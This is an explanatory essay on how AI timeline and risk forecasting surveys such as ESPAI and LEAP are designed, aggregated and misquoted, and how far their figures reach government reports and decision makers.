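# How AI forecasting surveys inform governments, and whether the forecasts reach decision makers

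## What AI forecasting surveys are, and what it means for one to reach a decision maker

An AI forecasting survey asks a defined group of people when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do certain things and what good or harm may follow. Researchers usually send it to AI scientists, and sometimes to economists, policy specialists or experienced forecasters. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called an AI timeline, and a survey that collects such forecasts is called a timeline survey.

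Governments can use these forecasts when they write laws on AI. Such a law can take years to write and has to last for many more, so its drafters need some idea of what AI will be able to do in that time. The researchers who run the surveys often name policymakers among their intended readers, but policymakers may not read the results, and reading them may not change what they do.

### What a timeline survey asks

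Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked a typical version of the question in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist. Somebody might answer 2030, 2050 and 2100. Researchers combine everyone's answers, and people usually quote the combined year for a 50% chance.

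A survey's definition of HLMI matters as much as the year it reports. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) adopted the term in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* but defined it more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They noted that surveys with an easier definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. The years that two surveys report for HLMI can therefore refer to quite different machines. Grace's team also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation. This sounds nearly the same as HLMI, but the question draws very different answers.

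### Platforms, trend models and scenarios

Forecasting platforms, unlike invitation-only surveys, are open to anyone. On Metaculus, for example, anyone can enter a probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work) will arrive by a given date. The site combines the entries, which people revise when news breaks, and scores the forecasters once the answer is known. Whoever writes the question has to define in advance exactly what will count as AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, argue that this narrows the target and so probably makes the forecast dates earlier than in surveys with broader definitions.

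A trend model starts from measurements instead of opinions. The evaluation group METR estimates how long skilled people need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a new AI model succeeds half the time. Plotting those lengths against the models' release dates and extending the line gives a projected date for AI models to succeed at month-long tasks half the time. The forecast still depends on judgement about which tasks to use and whether the trend will continue.

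A scenario describes a possible future, with or without a probability. "AI 2027", by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a well-known example. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* summarises the worldview behind it as one in which AI takes over AI research, AI abilities surge, and a range of dangers to humanity follows. Planners can rehearse their response to a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is.

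In practice, these kinds of forecast overlap. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey has asked panel members which of several written scenarios the world will most resemble in 2030, and also what METR's measurements will be on a given date. An "AI forecast" that reaches an official may therefore be an expert's opinion about where a measured trend will go.

### The line of surveys

Müller and Bostrom trace AI forecasting surveys back to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Many were tiny: one covered 21 people at a 2009 conference, and another covered 35 at a 2011 conference. The surveys discussed below are larger, and are the main ones from Müller and Bostrom onwards. They include the Expert Survey on Progress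 in AI (ESPAI), a series from the research group AI Impacts, whose 2022 and 2023 rounds appear in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). LEAP comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which described the panel in *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

| Survey | When | Group | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | People at conferences on AI theory and on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 of 549 |
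| ESPAI 2016 (Grace and colleagues) | May–June 2016 | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML | 352 of 1,634 |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, with a corrected form in March 2020 | Authors at the same two conferences (NIPS now renamed NeurIPS) | 524 of 2,652, of which 296 were usable for forecasts |
| ESPAI 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | June–August 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
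| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Authors at six AI conferences and journals | 2,778 |
| LEAP (*Introducing LEAP*) | In waves since June 2025 | Computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, plus superforecasters and the public | About 340 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public |

Müller and Bostrom already had contact with some of the people they surveyed. Two of their four groups had attended conferences that one or both of them organised or hosted, and these groups had response rates of 49% and 65%, compared with 10% for the Greek association and 29% for the highly cited authors. The 2016 and 2019 surveys avoided this problem by inviting everyone who published at a large conference, but this left out people who work on AI without publishing there. Zhang's team also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016 and could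 match 49 of them, in a first attempt to track how the same forecasters' views changed.

LEAP is designed to survey the same panel repeatedly. It also includes superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term world events. By spring 2026 it had reached its eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Of its experts, 119 work on AI policy at organisations such as Brookings and RAND, which advise the officials who might read the forecasts.

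The intended audience has also shifted to include policymakers. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents that the answers would go into a paper and into Bostrom's book on superintelligence. By 2017 Grace's team was writing that its results would inform discussion among researchers and policymakers, and Zhang's team wrote that forecasts could improve policy. The Forecasting Research Institute lists "decision relevance" as one of LEAP's three principles, and the panel's main paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), opens by saying that policymakers routinely consult experts. Policymakers no doubt do consult experts, but that doesn't mean they read surveys of them, and a statement of purpose in an abstract is evidence only of what the researchers hoped.

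### What counts as using research

People who study how governments use social science have worried for half a century about whether research reaches decision makers, and they have a standard set of terms for describing it. Suppose a science ministry is considering a draft AI law with a clause that requires a review after ten years.

Instrumental use means that research changes a specific decision. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) defines it strictly, as a single study leading people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It would be instrumental use if the ministry cut the ten years to four because it had read a new timeline survey.

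In conceptual use, research changes how officials understand an issue without necessarily changing any particular decision. The ministry's staff may have thought of AI as a matter of privacy and biased hiring software. After reading the survey, they begin to talk about machines that could do most jobs and ask the next visiting expert different questions, but they leave the ten years in the clause unchanged.

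Symbolic use means citing a survey to support a position already held. For example, a minister who settled on a licensing scheme months ago might add the survey's figure on human extinction to a speech. An opponent of licensing could quote the same survey's date for full automation of labour, which in the ESPAI rounds is decades later than the date for HLMI.

These terms go back largely to Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy research, and her 1979 paper on the meanings of research utilisation, though the tidy set of three is a later condensation. As AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* sets out, Weiss described seven models. Instrumental use corresponds to her problem-solving model, conceptual use to what she called enlightenment, and symbolic use to parts of her political and tactical models. (In the tactical model the content of the research may hardly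 matter: an agency can point to the fact that a study is under way in order to deflect criticism.)

Weiss thought direct use was rare because it requires many conditions to hold at once. There must be a defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and people with the authority to make it. The findings must be clear, arrive before those people have made up their minds, and not conflict with strong political interests. A survey of conference authors about HLMI, run on the researchers' own schedule, will meet those conditions only by luck. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reaches a similar view of research in general. It quotes the political scientist William Gormley, who held that officials use science more often to support an opinion they already have than to form a new one. It also reports an estimate that programmes with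 evidence behind them received less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. AI timelines are therefore unlikely to steer many laws.

The three uses cannot be ranked from good to bad. The National Research Council defends politicians who cite studies for show, because opponents then find the evidence harder to ignore and the debate may improve. Weiss noted that ideas that gradually reach government can be half-true or wrong, and she called the result "endarkenment". A forecast year for "human-level AI" that is repeated without the survey's definition of the term is a likely example.

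The categories are also hard to apply to real cases. Outsiders can't directly observe how an official used a study, and the National Research Council doubts that officials themselves could say which kind of use they had made of it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) adds that research mixes with everything else that reaches a policymaker, so it is difficult to isolate what determined a decision.

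### Seeing, citing, believing, acting

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by asking about things that leave traces, such as whether an official has seen the forecast, cited it, believed it or acted on it. Landry and colleagues use a similar scale with six stages: researchers pass on their results, and practitioners read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a choice, and finally apply them. Using answers from 1,129 Canadian social scientists in 1998, they found that the main barrier was the first stage, passing results on at all. However, the researchers were judging their own influence. The scale also works only if each stage depends on the one before it, and there is good reason to doubt that for AI forecasts.

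Good evidence that a decision maker has seen a forecast would be a briefing note that includes it, a record of a meeting where a forecaster presented it, or officials who recognise the survey when asked about it. Publication, press coverage and high download counts aren't enough, because they don't show who read the forecast. Even an official who certainly received a forecast may have skimmed it, disbelieved it or set it aside.

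Citations are much easier to find, because they appear in public reports, speeches and hearing transcripts that anybody can search. A study that measures influence by counting citations will therefore find it mostly where people cite their sources. A citation shows that somebody who worked on the document knew of the forecast and thought it worth including. That person may have been a junior drafter or an outside contractor, and the minister who signed the foreword may never have noticed the figure. Writers also cite forecasts to show a range of opinion or to disagree with them.

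Researchers can learn what officials believe only by asking them, preferably in private and with the same question the survey's respondents answered. Even a close match between their answers and the survey's forecast is weak evidence that the survey influenced them, because an official who expects AGI around 2035 may have got the idea from the head of an AI company, a podcast or a relative. Researchers would get much stronger evidence by asking a group of officials for their estimates, showing the forecast to a randomly chosen half, and asking everyone again.

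An official can also believe a forecast without acting on it. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions because they differ in their values, resources and tolerance for risk. Conversely, an official can act on a forecast without having seen it. The William T. Grant Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a research-based curriculum without knowing about the research. Similarly, a ministry could draft an AI law using a date from a think tank's proposal, without having heard of the survey the think tank took it from.

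Evidence that a forecast led to action has to show that the decision would otherwise have been different. The best evidence would be a series of drafts in which a provision changes after the forecast arrives, with a memo or a witness explaining the change. Timing alone is weak evidence, because forecasts and laws have both become more common as AI has improved, and the same new model can easily prompt both a forecast and a law. In the ministry's case, someone would need to find an earlier draft that specified ten years, and then rule out that the four-year figure came from the length of a parliamentary term.

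## How a survey of researchers becomes a number that officials can quote

Thousands of people may answer a timeline survey, but an official will probably hear only a single year or percentage from it. Researchers make several choices in reducing the answers to that figure, and some of them move the year by decades. This section uses the 2023 round of ESPAI as its example because Grace and colleagues published their method in detail and released the data.

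### Who answered

Grace's team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. They received 2,778 replies from the working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

A low response rate distorts a survey's results most when the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The team described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that the survey wouldn't attract mainly people with strong views about danger. They also offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

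Afterwards the team compared 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, a drawback for a survey about technology that companies build. Most of the traits the team checked had no clear link to people's forecasts, but respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

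Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. This is some evidence that campaigners didn't dominate the survey. It also means the forecast comes mostly from people who had no special interest in the question and spent about 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire.

### Two ways of asking for a date

To keep the survey short, Grace's team gave each person only some of the questions. They then removed unusable answers. Some people, for example, gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. This left 1,714 forecasts for HLMI and 774 for the full automation of labour.

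They asked each of these questions in two formats and randomly assigned people to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities format, people estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, people estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The question format had a large effect on the forecasts. Among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years after 2023, in 2040. Among people who were given years and asked for probabilities, it reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers in either format. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two results, and the answers don't show which format comes closer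 to what people really think.

### Fitting the curves and averaging them

Each person's three answers make three points on a graph of probability against time. To combine answers given in different formats, the team needed a full curve for each person, giving a probability for every year. It used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the fitting changes some people's answers.

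In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. He refitted everyone's answers using his own curves, which pass through all three of each respondent's points. The combined result hardly changed, so officials needn't worry much about the choice of curve.

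Grace's team then combined the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The average reached 50% in 2047. That year isn't the average of the dates people gave, and it doesn't mean that half the researchers expect HLMI by then.

Averaging the dates would have given a useless result because some people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the fixed-probabilities answers, the average wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, and a handful of "nevers" is enough to produce that figure. The median answer in the same group is 70 years.

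Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%, because the median doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is from the others. In the real data, a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up in the early years, and a minority of firm sceptics pulls it down in the later years. Switching to the median therefore makes the combined curve start later and then climb more steeply.

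He also pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, giving each question equal weight. This table compares his combined forecast with the results of the original method, as he recalculated them:

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 (2116 as published) | 2843 |
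| Both questions pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Switching from the mean to the median has little effect on the 50% year when the questions stay separate. The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from pooling the questions. The median mainly changes the ends of the curve. It brings the 80% date for either event forward to 2103, while the original method puts the 80% date for full automation more than 700 years later.

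There is no agreed "correct" way to combine the answers. Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and he chose it because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years. Some specialists recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. Adamczewski couldn't use it because so many respondents' curves reached 0% or 100% that the combined result kept coming out as one or the other.

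### What an official learns from 2047 or 2116

The two published dates, one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and one for full automation, come from the same survey in the same month but are 69 years apart. HLMI covers every task, and full automation covers every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, a world with HLMI should have reached full automation or be very close to it.

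Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why the two questions produced different dates. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date.

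If the science ministry's draft law from the previous section passes in 2024, its ten-year review will fall in 2034. An official who has seen only the 2047 forecast will conclude that HLMI will probably arrive after that review but while younger staff are still working, whereas one who has seen only the 2116 forecast could leave the matter to future generations.

Neither will know about the lower end of the curves, which is arguably more useful for a law about risk. In the survey, the chance of HLMI reaches 10% in 2027, seven years before the review, and the chance of full automation reaches 10% in 2037, three years after it. A ten-year wait looks too long on the HLMI figures but tolerable on the full automation figures.

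Respondents were also told to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so neither date is a forecast of unemployment. A labour ministry that planned for mass redundancies in 2047 would be misreading the survey.

A single date also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the combined curve in the published charts measures how precisely the team knows the average, so it shrinks as the sample grows, even if respondents disagree just as much. Adamczewski replaced it with the range covering the middle half of respondents, which on his pooled question runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests saying that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

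He also checked which date people quote. Among 20 articles citing the survey on the first two pages of Google Scholar results, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This sample is tiny, mostly academic, and not direct evidence about briefing notes, but it suggests that writers quote the earlier HLMI date much more often than the later date for full automation.

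Adamczewski argues that publishing the dates separately makes this selective quotation easier, and that one pooled date would prevent it. The objection is that the pooled date, 2073, answers neither question. He replies that Grace's team already pool answers from two question formats, which also give different results. That is a fair point, but the two formats plainly ask about the same event, while respondents may have had different events in mind when asked about tasks and about occupations. Quoting both dates, along with the years by which the forecasts give a 10% chance, seems safer than quoting 2073, though it takes more space in a minister's briefing.

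### "Half of AI researchers"

The 2022 round of ESPAI is also the source of the often-repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. That round had 738 respondents, but the team put its extinction questions to small random groups of them.

One group of 149 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another 162 people answered a narrower version, in which the cause was humans' inability to control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues report medians of 5% or 10% on their extinction questions, and a median of 10% means that half of those who answered gave 10% or more. The claim about "half of AI researchers" most likely began with the control question. If so, it refers to half of 162 people, who were under 4% of those the team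 had invited.

The claim also leaves out part of the question's wording. "Disempowerment" covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, and a respondent could have answered 10% while thinking mainly of those. The question also set no time limit.

The claim has better support from a question that more people answered. In 2022, 559 people divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Close to half of them (48%) put at least 10% on "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction, but they were told to assume that HLMI would exist. In 2023, the share on the same question fell to 38%.

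The 2023 round put the extinction questions to many more people:

| Wording in 2023 | People who answered | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

So the popular claim was roughly right about the people who answer such surveys, even though its original basis was thin. In the table, the control question got slightly higher answers than the general one. It should have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, and chance could explain a gap of four points. Naming a cause may also have raised the answers by making the outcome easier to imagine. Either way, officials shouldn't give much weight to a difference of a few percentage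 points.

In their article, Grace and colleagues describe the same results as "at least" 10% in the abstract and as "greater than" 10% in one passage of the main text. This difference could change the headline figure a lot, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a good many of them probably wrote exactly 10%.

Question format affects estimates of probabilities like these far more than estimates of dates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking, and were much lower when people first saw example odds for other rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers, so their answers may vary less with the format, but nobody has shown this.

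A survey that doesn't ask for a probability can produce a different headline. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on more than 4,000 researchers who answered an open question about what worried them most. Its answer to the title question is that the survey "suggests not". This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name something nearer as the biggest worry. In ESPAI 2023, the scenario that the largest share of respondents found worthy of substantial or extreme concern was false information, at 86%. An official who has seen only one of the two surveys could conclude that AI researchers are frightened of extinction or that they aren't, depending on which one it was.

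Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is an opinion about policy, whereas ESPAI mostly collects forecasts. The nearest ESPAI question, from 2023, was about which rate of AI progress would make people most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. The two results don't show that support for a slowdown rose from a third to more than half, because favouring a slowdown is different from feeling optimistic about one. Measuring a change would require putting the same question to the same kind of researcher.

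### The 23% chance that wasn't one

LEAP's designers tried to avoid several of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asks mostly about outcomes that can be checked later, and it collects written reasons along with the numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

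The institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. No measurement could settle which scenario best matched reality, so to get an answer it could score, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would vote for each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

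When the institute announced LEAP's first results in November 2025, it reported a forecast that 23% of the panel would vote "rapid" as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Two invented panellists show why the difference matters. Anna is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that about a quarter of the panel will vote "rapid". Ben sees a 25% chance of progress so obviously rapid that everyone votes "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both might enter 25%, although Anna thinks there is almost no chance that "rapid" will win the vote and Ben thinks there is a 25% chance. The survey recorded only the percentage, so its results can't show which of these beliefs a panellist held.

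Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the institute had announced its results, was the first to raise the problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) began with a different complaint, that panellists had to pick one of three scenarios even if none fitted. "Rapid" could therefore be the best match even in a world without the prize-worthy novels. The institute had left the words "best matching" out of its summary, but quickly agreed to put them back.

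Bouchard then noticed that the figures might not be probabilities. After making little headway with this argument, Bouchard passed it to titotal, a pseudonymous writer with more of a reputation for mathematics. The institute accepted the point after an exchange with titotal and changed both the report and its announcement by early December. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which titotal wrote afterwards, sets out what had gone wrong.

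After a correction, *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate but much harder to quote in a speech. An automatically generated summary under the announcement still gave the old version, a "23% chance" of very rapid progress. Anyone who had copied the figure in the first three weeks after publication would have had no particular reason to recheck it.

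In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the forecasting firm Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post on LEAP's fifth wave made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment makes its money from human superforecasters, so it had an interest in the matter. But the complaint is still important because a busy official is much more likely to read the blog post than the report.

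### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June. It was the first wave to repeat an earlier question, in which panellists forecast where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on the Technological Richter Scale. The writer Nate Silver uses this scale to rank inventions up to level 10, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the average superforecaster's rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

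These figures come from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new panel members can't explain the rise. A change in respondents is harder to rule out for ESPAI, because the team added four publication venues between 2022 and 2023, when its HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. However, respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

The June post also has a new date for AGI, and its heading gives the median expert forecast as 2050. The institute first asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked which year they expected this to happen, assuming that it does. The 2050 forecast comes from the second question, so it leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees.

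Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and even odds some years later, probably in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people, but a briefing note that put even odds at 2050 would put them too early.

The post defines AGI in two different ways. In the main text, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. A footnote describes it as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a stricter standard.

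LEAP's superforecasters gave a median year of 2047, the same as ESPAI's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the two dates are for different things. ESPAI's is for machines that can do every task, including laying bricks and performing surgery, while LEAP's is for office work and assumes that the panel will agree at some point this century. An official who saw both dates could easily mistake them for agreement between two independent groups.

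LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, relied more heavily on conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a stated event occurs first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports such forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow.

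Someone will probably quote the 10% without the "if". A more careful reader might try to estimate the overall risk by weighting each figure by how likely that kind of progress is. The 23% from November 2025 was never the probability of rapid progress, so using it as a weight would repeat the original mistake.

### How old the answers are

Researchers answered ESPAI 2023 in October 2023. A preprint followed in 2024, and the journal article appeared in October 2025. Peer review improves a paper's standing with officials, but the opinions in this one were two years old when the journal published it.

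Forecasts of this kind can change a lot in two years. ESPAI's HLMI date moved by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after barely moving in the previous six years. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for AGI on Metaculus went from 2039 to 2031 while the 2023 article was on its way to publication. These changes don't show what the survey's respondents would have said in October 2025, but an official who read the article that month and took 2047 as current opinion was relying on answers given less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

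LEAP is much faster. It finished collecting answers for its second wave on 15 September 2025 and released the results eight weeks later, on 10 November. Even so, a forecast can be out of date by the time it is published. In the fourth wave, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's own post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the forecast came out.

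In the eighth wave, the question became out of date while panellists were still answering it. When the survey opened, METR's best measured result was a model that could complete software tasks 1.5 hours long 80% of the time. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so only some panellists could have known about it when they answered.

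Government action soon after a survey closes can also make its results harder to interpret. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both, so the order didn't restrict an initial public release and the question stayed open. Anyone who received the 50% figure after the order would have needed to know the question's definition to understand why the order didn't count.

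## How official reports and scientific assessments cite the forecasts

### From a date to a set of scenarios

In October 2016 a committee of the US National Science and Technology Council quoted Müller and Bostrom's AI timeline survey in a White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee wrote that half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

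The sentence reports the survey's median correctly but leaves out how few people responded. It also leaves out the survey's year for a 10% chance, 2022, which was then only six years away.

The White House report included the 2040 forecast, but none of the committee's recommendations depended on it. The committee wrote that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified. It was more interested in how repeated surveys could show changes in expert judgement, and it recommended that a government subcommittee track milestones in AI and report on them to senior officials.

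In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science prepared *Future Risks of Frontier AI* for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper describes five possible versions of 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints", without ranking them by likelihood. It says the evidence is too thin to rule out that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but that many experts think this very unlikely. A minister can't tell from that wording whether those experts would put the probability at one in a million or at 5%, the lower of ESPAI's medians for extinction or similar disempowerment.

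The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published that May, describes the future course of general-purpose AI as "remarkably uncertain" and reports that its contributors continue to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". The UK government published the full version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), that January, ahead of a summit in France. Its opening summary has nearly the same sentence about disagreement. Neither summary gives the number of experts on each side.

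### The forecasts in the 2026 safety report

The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was more specific. It added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, with the stated aim of helping policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

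More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The UK's minister for AI and an Indian cabinet minister wrote forewords, neither of which mentions a forecast.

In the edition's section on AI capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues quote narrower forecasts, probably from early LEAP results, and give no date for HLMI or AGI. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. They expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 and driverless vehicles to still be uncommon by then.

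The mathematics forecast went out of date within months. The safety report, published in February 2026, gave the best models' score as about 25%. In July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gave the leading score as 88%. The two scores may not cover exactly the same problems, but the UN figure includes research-level ones, so its set is unlikely to be easier. AI had passed a level that experts thought it had even odds of reaching by 2030, and the February edition was no longer a reliable guide to its mathematical ability.

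Forecasts of the speed of AI progress are more useful to planners but harder to interpret. In a pilot study, superforecasters and experts in AI forecasting estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues write that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects.

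The safety report doesn't specify whose estimates these were. The experts had started at 20%, so the 18% is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a drop in the experts' estimate. If it is the superforecasters', their estimate more than doubled once they assumed that AI could do the research. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from different views about whether AI will become that good at research, rather than about what would happen if it did. The experts' estimate under the same assumption would help to settle this, but the report doesn't include it.

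Bengio's team also extended METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. In late 2025 the best agents could complete tasks that take people 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. METR measured a little over three hours in May 2026, so the first part of the projection came true early.

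### Four futures without probabilities

The OECD's scenarios come from its *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026), which Bengio and colleagues summarise. Each scenario describes AI in 2030, explains how that outcome might come about, and gives a historical comparison.

If progress stalls, as it did with the speed of passenger aircraft around 1960, AI in 2030 will do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support. If progress only slows, as it did in antibiotic discovery after the easy antibiotics had been found, AI will be a useful assistant that still can't properly learn new skills.

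If progress continues at its recent pace, AI will do many professional computer-based tasks that take a person a month, with people setting the general direction. The OECD compares this pace with the decades in which computer chips doubled in power every two years. If progress accelerates, as it did in DNA sequencing after 2000, AI will match or surpass people at cognitive work but will still mostly lag behind them at physical tasks.

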